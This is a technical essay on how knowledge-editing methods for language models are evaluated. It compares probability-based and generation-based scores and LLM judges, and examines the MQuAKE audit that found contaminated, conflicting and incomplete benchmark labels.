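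How large this failure appears depends heavily on the score. Adding "not" to the test prompt lowers MEMIT's exact-match score on CounterFact by 29 points but its comparison score by only 8. On Wiki-Counterfact, the model almost never gives the new object after "not", so a user would seldom see the false answer, but it still assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one in 80% of cases.

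The paper overstates its results in two ways. It describes all the methods as collapsing on all four datasets, but an exact-match score of 6.2% after "not" is not a collapse. The text also says that these unwanted answers are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact than elsewhere, but the tables show the opposite.

The paper doesn't test the unedited models either. If Llama 3 often ignores "not" anyway, editing doesn't account for all of the 69%. This objection applies less to the reverse test because that test ends with an ordinary positive prompt. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the unedited model preferred the new object on such prompts in only 7.6% of cases. In the reverse test, the model preferred the new object in 93.8% of cases after an edit that denied it.

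A second test is to ask the edited model whether the new fact is true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 gives the new object in 98.2% of cases but labels the new fact true in only 64.6%. For Qwen2.5 the figures are 93.4% and 37.3%. These gaps are too large to dismiss, although the second figure in each pair leaves out facts that the model labeled true both before and after the edit.

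### A gap that exists before any edit

The comparison also affects measurements of locality. Liu and colleagues define two accuracies for questions whose answers an edit should not change. S-accuracy is the share of questions to which the model gives exactly the dataset's answer, and C-accuracy is the neighbourhood score. They measured both on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct before editing it, and again split the questions by whether the model's free answer agreed with the dataset.

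| Unedited model | S-accuracy | C-accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Questions where its free answer agreed (51%) | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| Questions where its free answer disagreed (49%) | 0.0% | 81.2% |

The two measures differ by 68 points although the model is unchanged. As on ZsRE, S-accuracy is too strict. Only 36% of the answers that agreed with the dataset matched it exactly.

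C-accuracy is too lenient. When the model's own answer differed from the dataset's, the model still gave the dataset's answer a higher probability than the new object in 81% of cases. Choosing between two candidates is much easier than answering a question, particularly when one is a false answer that the dataset's designers picked for its low probability. Liu and colleagues note that easily predicted tokens can also raise one candidate's probability, whatever the question.

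They then tested how well each measure detects damage. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects unrelated knowledge, and they varied it by a factor of 10,000. The model's most probable next token stayed the same on 95.4% of unrelated prompts with the strongest protection and on 74.1% with the weakest. Over the same range, C-accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. C-accuracy changes only if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, so it misses cases where the model now gives some third answer.

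Liu and colleagues conclude that the existing locality measures correlate only weakly with the strength of the protection. On CounterFact with Llama 3, this is true of S-accuracy, which has a rank correlation of 0.20, but not of C-accuracy, which has one of 0.87. As the protection weakens, C-accuracy falls by 9 points with GPT2-XL and 17 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its correlations are 0.97 and 1.00. C-accuracy therefore puts the settings roughly in the right order, though it greatly understates the change on Llama 3.

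### What the comparison can support

The efficacy score is useful because it can detect a partial change that never appears in the output. The new object only has to become more probable than the old one, not more probable than every other answer. In the CounterFact experiments by Liu and colleagues, WISE raises efficacy from 7.6% to 18.0%. This is a poor result for an editor, but it suggests that the edits had some effect, which is useful to know when developing a new method. The magnitude is even more informative because it changes continuously, while the score changes only when one object becomes more probable than the other.

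Comparing the two probabilities also takes few resources, which makes large searches practical. The tester needs only the probabilities of two short answers and doesn't have to generate text or pay for a judge. The Mamba paper used these scores to test ROME on three kinds of weight matrix across all the layers of the model, and found that one kind gave the best results. A search like this compares edits to the same model on the same prompts, so scores that are too high everywhere can still show which locations are better, provided they aren't all close to 100%.

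Comparing probabilities is also useful when the model is weak. Before any edit, GPT2-XL gives exactly the dataset's answer to only 10.5% of the CounterFact locality questions, but it gives that answer a higher probability than the new object on 77.8%. An edit can therefore lower the exact-match score by at most 10.5 points, while the comparison can show a much larger decline. Meng and colleagues introduced the score in 2022 while working with models of this kind, many of which could not reliably answer a question in a form that a tester could mark.

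An efficacy score of 95% means that, after the editing prompt, the new object is more probable than the old one for 95% of the edits. It doesn't show that the model would state the new object, keep to it in a longer answer or reject its negation. A low score is stronger evidence of failure than a high score is of success. When the objects are single tokens, an edit that fails the comparison can't produce the new object as the first token in greedy decoding, so a researcher can reject a method with a low score without generating any text.

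## Judging freely generated answers, and the errors this makes

After an edited model answers a question freely, the tester must decide whether the answer states the new fact. A person could easily judge one answer, but comparing six editing methods on 10,000 questions requires an automatic rule. Researchers use several such rules, and each misjudges different kinds of answers.

### The rules

Exact match is the strictest rule, although testers often ignore capitals and punctuation. A looser rule is to pass any answer that contains the new object.

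The strict rule in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* also requires that the old object not appear in the 50 tokens searched. This is meant to catch models that give the new answer and then go back to the old one.

An LLM judge doesn't search for a string, so it can take the meaning of the answer into account.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests an edit by searching one generated output for both the old and the new object, ignoring case. The model generates only as many tokens as the longer of the two objects has. Efficacy is the share of outputs that contain the new object. To measure locality, the tester asks about neighbouring subjects and counts the outputs that contain the old object. The same test works for ordinary language models and diffusion models.

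### Five answers to one question

Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the tester asks which university he attended. The table shows how each rule would mark five invented answers.

| Answer | Exact match | New object appears | New appears, old does not | Fixed length | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "University of Michigan" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
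| "UMich" | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| "University of Michigan. In fact, the only university he attended was Trinity College." | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| "He did not attend the University of Michigan." | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Fail |
| "He attended the University of Michigan, although older records name Trinity College." | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Fail (wrong) | Pass |

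The fixed-length rule covers only three tokens here, while the others cover the whole answer. The last column shows what a judge should decide if it follows Yang and colleagues' instructions, though a real judge may decide otherwise.

Exact match never counts a wrong answer as correct, so its score is a lower limit on the share of correct answers. The simple search counts some wrong answers as correct and some correct answers as wrong, so its score can be above or below that share.

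Requiring the old object to be absent catches the contradiction only because the answer contains the full name "Trinity College". If the answer had continued "In fact, he only attended Trinity" or "he only attended Ohio State", it would have passed. The same requirement rejects the last answer, which is correct but gives more information than it needed to.

The fixed-length rule passes the contradiction because the output ends after "University of Michigan". It rejects the denial, but only because the first three tokens don't reach the university's name. It rejects the last answer for the same reason, and would reject almost any full-sentence answer. This problem matters less on CounterFact, where the prompt is an unfinished sentence and the object can come next.

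Aliases cause errors under every rule except the judge. A tester can add a list of accepted names, but the strict rule also needs a list for the old object. Names of universities have more variants than names of languages, which may be one reason why MEMIT does worse on ZsRE than on CounterFact. Under the strict rule, it succeeds on 48.7% of ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 90.9% of CounterFact edits. But the two datasets also differ in the form of their prompts, and the paper doesn't separate the causes.

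Plain text searches also misjudge some answers because one name contains another. "Somalia" contains "Mali", so an edit that should install "Mali" passes if the model answers "Somalia". If the old object is "New York" and the new one is "New York City", no answer can contain the new object without the old one, so every attempt fails the strict rule. Searching for whole words fixes the first problem but not the second.

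### When the old object appears later in the text

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* supports its strict rule with five real outputs in which the edited model gives the new object and later mentions the old one.

| Edited fact | New object | Old object | How the old object appears | Does it contradict the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Durand's position | Pope | Bishop | The text calls him the bishop of Rome | No, the pope is the bishop of Rome |
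| Jalil Lespert's mother tongue | Dutch | French | He has a good understanding of French | No |
| The language people understand in Colombia | English | Spanish | Spanish is the official language and widely spoken | Partly |
| Greta Van Susteren's employer | BBC | CNN, apparently | The text calls her a CNN host but says she works for the BBC | Unclear |
| Melilla's continent | Europe | Africa | The city is in the far north of Africa | Yes |

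The paper presents these as cases in which the model reverts to the old answer, but only the output about Melilla clearly shows this. The strict rule detects mentions, and a mention can be harmless. Five hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the strict rule underestimates the success of some editors.

The number of tokens that the tester searches also affects the score. The paper uses 50 tokens in its main experiment and 10 in a later one, apparently with the same model and otherwise the same set-up. In both, a distracting sentence comes before the editing prompt. These are the success rates for MEMIT:

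| The distracting sentence is about something related to | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| The old object | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| The new object | 88.7% | 88.0% |

A longer output gives both the new object and the old object more chances to appear, so it could raise or lower the score. The score falls most when the distracting sentence is related to the old object. In one of the paper's examples, the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and the sentence before the prompt is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. A model that continues for 50 tokens after that sentence may well mention basketball, whether or not it still says that Jordan played it. Some of the 14-point difference therefore probably comes from mentions of the old object that don't mean the edit failed.

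Context can also produce false successes. When the sentence before the question contains the new object, the unedited Llama 3 passes the strict rule in 40.1% of cases, compared with 1.3% without context. For the unedited Mistral, the figures are 32.6% and 1.0%. Both models are probably repeating or building on a word from the prompt. A tester who puts text before the question should therefore also report the unedited model's score with the same text.

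Yang and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they cut each answer off at a natural stopping point, such as the first full stop. In the outputs about Durand and Lespert, the old object appears only in the second sentence, so their judge would not be given it. But the judge would also miss a real contradiction in the second sentence. In the invented example, it would be given only "University of Michigan" and would pass the answer.

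The scores for normal answering cover roughly one sentence, and the 50-token search covers two or three, so neither measures whether a model that writes a page about Watts Humphrey keeps to the new fact until the end. To measure that, a tester would have to record separately whether the text states the new fact and whether anything later in the text contradicts it, because a single pass or fail combines the two.

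### Outputs of one token

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that 20,534 of the 20,877 new objects it counted in CounterFact, or 98%, are a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary. If the old object is also one token long, the fixed-length test generates one token and stops. Most of the CounterFact results therefore show only whether the model's next token is the new object.

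Searching the output for both objects is still useful because it separates two kinds of failure. If the output contains the old object, the edit hasn't displaced the old fact. If it contains neither, the model has given a third answer, and the edit may have damaged the model. However, the search can't detect a contradiction in which the model gives both objects, because the output is only as long as the longer one. The paper also calculates efficacy from the new object alone, so the score doesn't separate the two failures.

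The paper also tested longer outputs of 8, 16 and 32 tokens on two diffusion models. Efficacy stayed at 82–86% for LLaDA and 93–95% for Dream. This shows that the edits work when the model isn't given the answer's length. Text after the new object can't lower the score under this rule, so the longer outputs may still have been inconsistent.

To study longer objects, the paper used 200 facts for each object length from KAMEL, a dataset whose answers vary widely in length. As the new object grew from one token to four, efficacy fell from 98% to 89% for Llama 3 and from 92% to 27% for LLaDA.

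The marking rule could explain part of Llama 3's decline. A model that puts "the" before a four-token name reaches the length limit before the name's last token, and longer names also have more short forms that a model might give instead. But the rule doesn't explain LLaDA's decline well. When the researchers changed only how they computed the edit, so that it also prepared the model for partly filled-in answers, LLaDA's efficacy on four-token objects rose to 73% under the same rule.

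Among LLaDA's failed outputs for objects of two to four tokens, between 60% and 74% had at least one correct token in the right place. Some of these may have been acceptable answers, such as a surname without the first name, while others were probably wrong names that shared a common word with the right one. Only a person or an LLM judge could tell them apart, because the match ratio would give both partial credit and a text search would reject both.

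Locality scores from a text search have to be compared with the unedited model's score, because a model that never knew an answer fails with or without an edit. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, the unedited Llama 3 scores 48.1% for locality and MEMIT scores 34.7%. MEMIT therefore lowered locality by about 13 points, although its score is 65 points short of 100%. PMET, an editor that builds on MEMIT, scores 47.5%, so it did almost no damage by this measure.

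### How far to trust an LLM judge

An LLM judge can grade all five invented answers correctly, but a tester has to check that it does. Yang and colleagues state that, in their human validation, the judge agreed with people better than exact match did. They don't report how many answers people marked, how many people took part or how often they agreed with the judge.

Those figures matter because a judge's errors affect weak and strong editors differently. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is then

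score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. An editor with a true success rate of 60% scores 59%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. An editor with a true success rate of 2% scores 6.8%, more than three times its true rate.

Yang and colleagues' scores put some limits on these errors. With the instruction and a natural stop, GRACE scores 0.000 on 3,000 questions, so the judge accepted at most one answer. Nearly all 3,000 answers were wrong, because GRACE's edits had hardly any effect in that test. The judge therefore seems very good at rejecting plainly wrong answers.

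The judge also accepts correct answers. When FT-M receives the bare question and the output ends at the target's length, every output matches the new object exactly, and the judge gives a score of 1.000.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, might also reject a new object because it is false, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. It is prompted to grade answers against the target, but the only worked example in the prompt, about the names of Barack Obama's children, has a true target. However, the judge accepts 91.6% of FT-M's answers on CounterFact with Llama-3-8b, so it rejects at most 8.4% of them for being false.

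The uncertain cases lie between these extremes, and the prompt is unclear about some of them. One of its examples of an incorrect answer names only one of Obama's two daughters. According to the explanation that follows, the incorrect answers contradict the target or repeat the answer, but an incomplete answer does neither. The prompt also doesn't name the old object, so a judge that reads "although older records name Trinity College" has to infer that this doesn't contradict the target.

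A useful validation would have people mark a random sample of answers from each editor, because editors fail in different ways. Models edited with GRACE mostly still give the old answer, while those edited with FT-M often give the new answer and then keep writing. Researchers should then report *a* and *b* separately, because overall agreement can mislead. If only 2% of an editor's answers are correct, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 98% of the time. If *b* is around 5%, a sample of about 450 wrong answers would estimate it to within 2 percentage points.

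### What recent papers measure

Recent papers don't agree on one rule, and some still don't generate answers at all. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces an editor that chooses which of the model's layers to change for each fact. The paper uses the comparison of probabilities on CounterFact and, on ZsRE, top-1 accuracy, which checks whether the new object's tokens are the most probable. The unedited Llama-3-8B already scores 36.6% for efficacy on ZsRE, so this measure almost certainly gives partial credit.

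Wang and colleagues point out a flaw in the measure they use on CounterFact. When the two objects differ in length, the measure drops the extra tokens from the longer one, so it may compare only the beginning of a long name. They therefore also report several editors' top-1 accuracy on CounterFact after 8,000 edits made one at a time.

The ranking changes under top-1 accuracy, the stricter measure. AlphaEdit leads when probabilities are compared, with 73.1% to HiEdit's 66.5%, but its top-1 accuracy is 11.6%, below HiEdit's 31.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning falls from 65.2% to 0.3%, below the unedited model's 1.0%.

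Almost all of CounterFact's new objects are single tokens for Llama 3, so top-1 accuracy on CounterFact is close to the share of edits after which greedy decoding would begin with the new object. This accuracy is a good substitute for a very short generated answer, but it doesn't measure what the model would write next.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, mainly study how much mathematical and coding ability a model keeps after thousands of edits, but they also report two pairs of scores for the edits themselves. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-Instruct with the usual settings, the model scores 96.1% for "ES" but 83.0% for efficacy, and 83.1% for "PS" but 44.3% for generalization. Meng and colleagues introduced the abbreviations ES and PS for comparisons of probabilities. If they mean the same thing here, the PS score makes the edits appear to carry over to paraphrases almost twice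 as often as the generalization score does.

Researchers often inherit a measure along with the code and results they build on. Wang and colleagues ran the competing editors with code from the AlphaEdit and RLEdit projects, and took their standard measures from earlier papers, including the RLEdit paper. Researchers who use EasyEdit can report results from both the older teacher-forced test and the procedure by Yang and colleagues.

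## Errors and conflicting edits in the MQuAKE multi-hop benchmark

Even a perfect judge gives the wrong mark if the dataset lists the wrong answer. This is a serious problem in MQuAKE, the multi-hop benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, when researchers apply the edits from many test cases to one model. Each case has its own questions, edits and labels.

In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Shaochen Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark, which Zexuan Zhong and colleagues had created, and found five types of error. Most come from how the benchmark's designers chose the edits.

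### How a case comes about

Zhong and colleagues started with Wikidata and kept 37 common relations, such as employer, spouse and capital. They also kept only the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia articles, because language models recall facts about well-known entities more reliably. From these, they sampled chains of two, three or four facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. To keep the chains natural, they applied a few rules, such as not repeating a relation within a chain and allowing a country as the object only in the last two facts.

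They then dropped every chain containing a fact that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall when prompted with eight worked examples. A model that doesn't know the facts in a chain can't answer the question with or without an edit, so its failure wouldn't be evidence about editing. But the filter only guarantees that GPT-J knows the facts. Before any edit, Vicuna-7B, the other model in their main experiment, recalled all the facts in only 61% of the cases.

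ChatGPT wrote three questions for each chain. It was instructed to name only the first subject, so that the model being tested has to work out the entities in between.

The edits came last. For each chain, Zhong and colleagues picked at random how many facts to edit, from one to all of them, and gave each of those facts a new object that suits the relation. They then rebuilt the rest of the chain from the new object. One case asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters:

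| Relation | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of *WALL-E* | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. James Watt's employer is an unedited fact from Wikidata that entered the chain only because of the first edit. Zhong and colleagues kept a set of edits only if the new chain could be completed, GPT-J could recall the chain's unedited facts, and the final answer had changed.

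The resulting dataset, MQuAKE-CF (for "counterfactual"), has 9,218 cases. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on a random subset of 3,000 cases, 1,000 for each chain length. Most later papers use the same subset, which the auditors call MQuAKE-CF-3K, or CF-3K for short.

A second dataset, MQuAKE-T (for "temporal"), has 1,868 cases with one edit each. Its edits are real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, such as the British Prime Minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. Most differences between the two versions were only changes in how Wikidata classifies things, so Zhong and colleagues restricted the edits to six relations likely to show real changes.

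### Why labels break when cases share edits

In MQuAKE, the label of an edited case is the answer that follows from Wikidata plus that case's own edits. But in a k-edit test, the researcher applies the edits of k cases together, and the model is supposed to adopt them all. The label is certain to be right only if none of the other cases in the test edits a fact in the chain that leads to it.

If a researcher edits only one case and asks only about that case, the edits cannot interfere with other facts in its chain. An edit can interfere with another fact only if the two have the same subject and relation, and no chain contains the same relation twice.

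With many cases, overlaps are hard to avoid because the chains draw on a small pool of well-known facts. Two of the nine sample chains in Zhong and colleagues' appendix, one about Gordon Moore and the other about Apple's watchOS, end with the fact that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. If an edit in one case changed the capital to Seattle, the correct answer to the other would also become Seattle.

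The next table gives the auditors' counts for each dataset. Each row includes the number of edited cases, because both kinds of contamination depend on it.

| Error | CF-3K (3,000 cases) | Full MQuAKE-CF (9,218 cases) | MQuAKE-T (1,868 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited-to-unedited contamination, 100 cases edited | 2,013 | 3,307 | 1,421 |
| Edited-to-edited contamination, all cases edited | 998 | 2,873 | 1 |
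| Conflicting edits | 3 | Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 50 |
| Missing information in the question | 672 | 2,830 | 233 |
| Duplicates | 4 | 47 | 4 |

### Edits that change the answers to unedited cases

Case 126 in CF-3K requires naming the continent of the country where the Indian actor Kamal Haasan is a citizen. Case 482 requires naming that country's capital. The edit in case 482 makes Haasan a citizen of the United States. If a researcher treats case 482 as edited and case 126 as unedited, the correct answer to case 126 becomes North America, but its label is still Asia.

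This contamination biases the score as well as adding noise. A model that ignores the edit and answers "Asia" is marked correct, and a model is marked wrong for applying the edit, which is what the benchmark is meant to reward.

To measure how often this happens, the auditors drew random sets of cases from CF-3K, treated them as edited and checked all the others. The table also gives their counts for contamination among the edited cases, with percentages calculated from the counts.

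| Cases edited | Unedited cases contaminated | Share of unedited cases | Edited cases contaminated | Share of edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 2,013 | 69% | 14 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1,772 | 89% | 265 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 910 | 91% | 619 | 31% |
| 3,000 | – | – | 998 | 33% |

The number of contaminated unedited cases falls after the second row because fewer unedited cases are left, but the share of unedited cases that are contaminated keeps rising. With 2,000 cases edited, only 90 of the remaining 1,000 have a label that is certain to be right.

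When 100 cases are edited, each one contaminates about 20 others on average. A few edits to facts about countries probably cause most of this contamination, because so many chains pass through a country shortly before they end. Edits to facts about one person, such as Haasan's citizenship, probably can't account for it.

If so, the count depends heavily on which cases are drawn, and the auditors report only one random draw for each setting. In the full dataset, a single edited case contaminated 62 others, while the one drawn from CF-3K contaminated none. With 100 cases edited, 36% of the unedited cases were contaminated in the full dataset, compared with 69% in CF-3K. The full dataset's chains are slightly shorter, averaging 2.7 facts instead of 3, which gives them fewer chances to overlap, but this difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. The figure of 2,013 is best read as one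 example of how much contamination 100 edited cases can cause.

MQuAKE-T has the same problem for a simpler reason. Suppose one case asks who is married to the British Prime Minister and another asks where the British Prime Minister was born. If only the first case is edited, a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is Prime Minister should answer "Southampton" to the second question, but the label for that unedited case is still New York, Boris Johnson's birthplace. Many cases in MQuAKE-T share an office holder, so editing 500 of them contaminates 97% of the rest.

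### Edits that change the answers to other edited cases

Contamination can also occur when every case is edited, because most cases leave some of their facts unedited. Two cases in CF-3K pass through Helsinki:

| | Case 1570 | Case 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Where the politician Matti Vanhanen worked | Where the company Housemarque has its headquarters |
| City | Helsinki | Helsinki |
| City's official language | Black Speech (edited) | Finnish |
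| Creator of the language | J. R. R. Tolkien | William Shakespeare (edited) |

After both sets of edits, the official language of Helsinki in every question about the city is Black Speech, which Tolkien invented for *The Lord of the Rings*. The right answer to case 1968 is therefore Tolkien, but the label is still Shakespeare. That label depends on an edit about who created Finnish, but that edit no longer affects the answer because the chain doesn't reach Finnish.

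The conflict affects only one case in this pair. Case 1570 contains no question about Finnish, so its label remains correct. The audit's main text reverses the two cases, but the detailed version in its appendix is clear.

When all 3,000 cases are edited, this type of contamination affects 998 of them. According to the dataset's statistics, 1,065 cases edit every fact in their chain, so they have no unedited fact for another case to change. The contamination therefore affects more than half of the 1,935 cases that are vulnerable to it.

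Applying the edits from all MQuAKE-T cases together contaminates only one case. The dataset's edits are real-world changes, and each case already includes the change relevant to its question. The other facts in the chain are rarely among the edited facts.

### Two new answers for one fact

Some edits contradict each other. Case 2566 changes the maker of the Ford Mustang from the Ford Motor Company to Nintendo, while cases 231 and 2707 change it to Fiat. An editor that stores edits as text would hold two incompatible sentences, and no method could match both labels.

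These three cases are the only ones of their kind in CF-3K, and they matter only when the researcher edits case 2566 together with at least one of the other two. The chance of this is about 0.2% in a random draw of 100 cases and about 19% in a draw of 1,000. It always happens when all 3,000 cases are edited, but even then it changes the overall score by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The full dataset has surprisingly few conflicting edits. If Zhong and colleagues had drawn a new object independently for every edit, edits to the same fact in different cases would usually have had different objects. Many cases do share edits. In the audit's cleaned version of the full dataset, the cases contain 16,739 edits in total, but only 7,252 distinct ones. The auditors corrected fewer than 50 conflicts to produce that version, so the original edits must already have agreed almost everywhere.

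The likely explanation is that Zhong and colleagues usually gave a fact the same new object wherever they edited it, although their paper doesn't describe such a step. For each case, they randomly chose whether to edit the fact. Reusing the same object would prevent most direct conflicts but not the Helsinki problem, in which one case edits a fact and another relies on the original.

### Questions that leave out a step

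In case 546, the chain of facts leads from the American theologian Albert Mohler to his employer, and then to the employer's religion. But none of ChatGPT's three questions mentions an employer, and one asks only which religion Mohler follows.

Mohler is the president of a Baptist seminary, so asking for his religion or his employer's gets much the same answer before any edit. The answers differ once an edit gives him a new employer. The question as written asks about Mohler's own religion, which doesn't depend on his employer, so a model that has learned the edit will be marked wrong for answering the question as written.

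The auditors count a case only if some part of the chain is missing from all three questions. They found 672 such cases in CF-3K, or 22%. The rate is 31% in the full dataset and 12% in MQuAKE-T. Unlike contamination, this error doesn't depend on how many cases the researcher edits, so it also affects tests with a single edited case.

Many more cases have one or two defective questions alongside a good one. The watchOS chain should lead to the capital of the country where the chief executive of watchOS's developer is a citizen. One of its three questions asks in which city the chief executive holds citizenship, which makes little sense and never mentions a capital. The other two are fine, so the case isn't among the 672. The defective question does little harm because a model passes if it answers any of the three correctly.

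Duplicates are the least serious error. They have the same first subject, chain, edits and answer, so they only give some questions double weight. CF-3K has four and the full dataset has 47. The audit gives the size of the full dataset as 9,218 cases in some places and 9,171 in another because the smaller figure excludes the 47 duplicates.

### How to find the errors

Most of these errors are easy to detect automatically, because each case lists its facts as triples. The auditors' checks amount to the following procedure for a test in which a chosen set of cases counts as edited:

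1. Collect the edits of all the chosen cases in one table, which lists each new object under its subject and relation.
2. For every case in the dataset, take the chain that leads to its label. This is the edited chain if the case is in the chosen set, and the original chain if it isn't.
3. For each fact that the case leaves unedited, look up the subject and relation in the table. If there is an entry, flag the case as contaminated. The contamination is edited-to-edited if the case is in the chosen set, and edited-to-unedited otherwise.
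4. For each fact that the case edits, look up the subject and relation as well. If the table lists more than one new object, flag the edits as conflicting.
5. For each relation in the chain, search the three questions for a word or phrase that expresses it. If none of the three contains one, flag the case for missing information.
6. Compare the complete chains of all cases and flag any that are identical.

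In the Haasan example, step 1 puts "United States" in the table under Haasan and citizenship. Case 126 relies on the same subject and relation but with the object "India", so step 3 flags it.

Steps 3 and 4 find every overlap between the edits and the chains if the dataset spells each name consistently. But an overlap doesn't always make the label wrong. If the edit had made Haasan a citizen of Japan, the chain for case 126 would still have changed, but the answer would have remained Asia. The contamination counts are therefore upper limits on the number of wrong labels. The difference could be noticeable for questions about continents, which have only a few possible answers, and small for questions about people. The auditors don't report how many final answers change.

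Step 5 is less exact. The auditors compiled a list of synonyms for each relation and acknowledge that such lists can't be complete. The search therefore flags a question that expresses a relation in an unlisted way, even though nothing is missing. It can also overlook a question that is missing a relation, if a listed word appears there but refers to something else. The count of 672 is therefore an estimate, and the audit doesn't give an error rate for it.

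### What "33% or 76%" means

According to the audit's abstract, up to "33% or 76%" of the questions and labels in MQuAKE are corrupted. The two percentages come from different datasets and different ways of testing, and the audit also gives a third, 67%.

| Figure | Dataset | Cases edited | Cases tested | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | CF-3K | All 3,000 | All 3,000 | 998 |
| 67% | CF-3K | 100 | All 3,000 | 2,013 |
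| 76% | MQuAKE-T | 100 | All 1,868 | 1,421 |

Only the first figure applies to how Zhong and colleagues used their benchmark. In their k-edit tests, and in most later papers, researchers apply the edits from k cases and ask questions only about those cases. These tests include no unedited cases, so wrong labels on such cases can't affect the results. The auditors say this plainly in the body of their paper, but a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that three quarters of the published results on MQuAKE-T rest on wrong labels. Under the original protocol, contamination affects at most one of MQuAKE-T's 1,868 cases.

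The 33% figure is also the maximum under that protocol. The contamination rate for CF-3K is 14% when 100 cases are edited together and zero when only one is edited. In their main comparison of editors, Zhong and colleagues applied each case's edits separately, so contamination can't explain why the editors did so badly.

The auditors still have a good reason to test unedited cases. A deployed model answers far more questions about unedited facts than about edited ones, and a test restricted to edited cases can't show whether an editor interferes with the rest. In one of their examples, the model must name the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. It correctly identifies the country as India, but the retrieval editor MeLLo then fetches the unrelated edit that Carnatic music comes from Poland, and the model looks for the capital of Poland. The original protocol would reveal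 this failure only if the question belonged to an edited case.

It's fair to say, then, that MQuAKE's labels can't be used to test locality when many edits are active. Calling 76% of the dataset corrupted goes further, because Zhong and colleagues never offered the labels for that purpose.

In another respect, the 33% is too low, because it counts only contamination and not questions with missing information, which are just as common under the original protocol. The audit doesn't report how many cases have both errors. When all 3,000 cases of CF-3K are edited, the share with at least one error is between 33% (if every question with missing information also belongs to a contaminated case) and 56% (if none does). If the two errors are unrelated, it is about 48%.

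### Who found the errors, and when

Other researchers noticed parts of the problem before the audit appeared. In February 2024, a submission on GMeLLo, another editor for multi-hop questions, showed two examples of questions that didn't match their chains but didn't count how many there were. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editor that checks each step of a model's reasoning against the stored edits. It also found that edits from other cases break the answers to 998 of the 3,000 cases in the subset, and proposed leaving those cases out.

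The auditors credit Wang and colleagues with this finding and assume that their own 998 cases are the same ones. The matching number is some evidence that both groups counted correctly, but the two papers aren't fully independent, since Yiwei Wang and Kai-Wei Chang worked on both. The audit goes further than the earlier paper by covering all three datasets and different numbers of edits, and by reporting the contamination of unedited cases, the conflicting edits, the duplicates and the number of incomplete questions.

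The auditors also reported their findings to the MQuAKE paper's two lead authors, who confirmed them. Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-case subset in September 2024. In the current version of their paper, they thank Shaochen Zhong, under the name Henry, for pointing out the problem. The correction removed both the conflicting edits and the contamination between edited cases from the subset, but did not cover the full dataset or MQuAKE-T.

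## How the MQuAKE errors change reported scores, and the repairs

Wrong labels lower the scores of good editors the most, because they deny credit for correct answers, and an editor that fails gives a wrong answer whatever the label. When a researcher applies all the edits in CF-3K, contamination affects 998 of the 3,000 labels. If all 998 are wrong, a perfect editor matches the other 2,002 labels and scores 67%.

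Other features of the benchmark raise scores. Most researchers count a case as correct if the model answers any one of its three questions correctly, test only the edited cases, or do both. Researchers have also trained some editing methods on data that closely resemble the test data.

### Strong editors gain the most from correct labels

Shaochen Zhong and colleagues, the auditors, released repaired versions of the datasets under the name MQuAKE-Remastered. They ran two retrieval editors, MeLLo and their own GWalk, on the old and new versions. GWalk stores the edits as triples in a graph instead of as sentences, and works as follows:

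1. It extracts the first subject from the question and has the model break the rest into a sequence of relations, such as "citizenship" and "official language".
2. It searches the graph for a similar subject, then for a similar relation attached to that subject. Both similarities must exceed a threshold.
3. If it finds an edit, it takes the new object as the answer. Otherwise the model answers from its own knowledge.
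4. The answer becomes the subject for the next relation, and the search repeats until no relations are left.

One case asks for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and an edit changes the chief executive to Parag Agrawal. MeLLo retrieved an edit about the chief executive of CBS instead, so the model continued with its own answer, Elon Musk. GWalk found the right edit because it searched for Twitter first.

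The table gives the auditors' results with Vicuna-7B v1.5, for edited and unedited cases combined. CF-3K-v2 is the correction the benchmark's creators made in 2024.

| Dataset | Cases edited | MeLLo | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-3K, original | 1,000 | 14.4% | 36.07% |
| CF-3K-v2 | 1,000 | 14.1% | 41.0% |
| CF-3K, Remastered | 1,000 | 14.63% | 57.37% |
| MQuAKE-T, original | All | 30.84% | 46.41% |
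| MQuAKE-T, Remastered | All | 44.37% | 54.88% |

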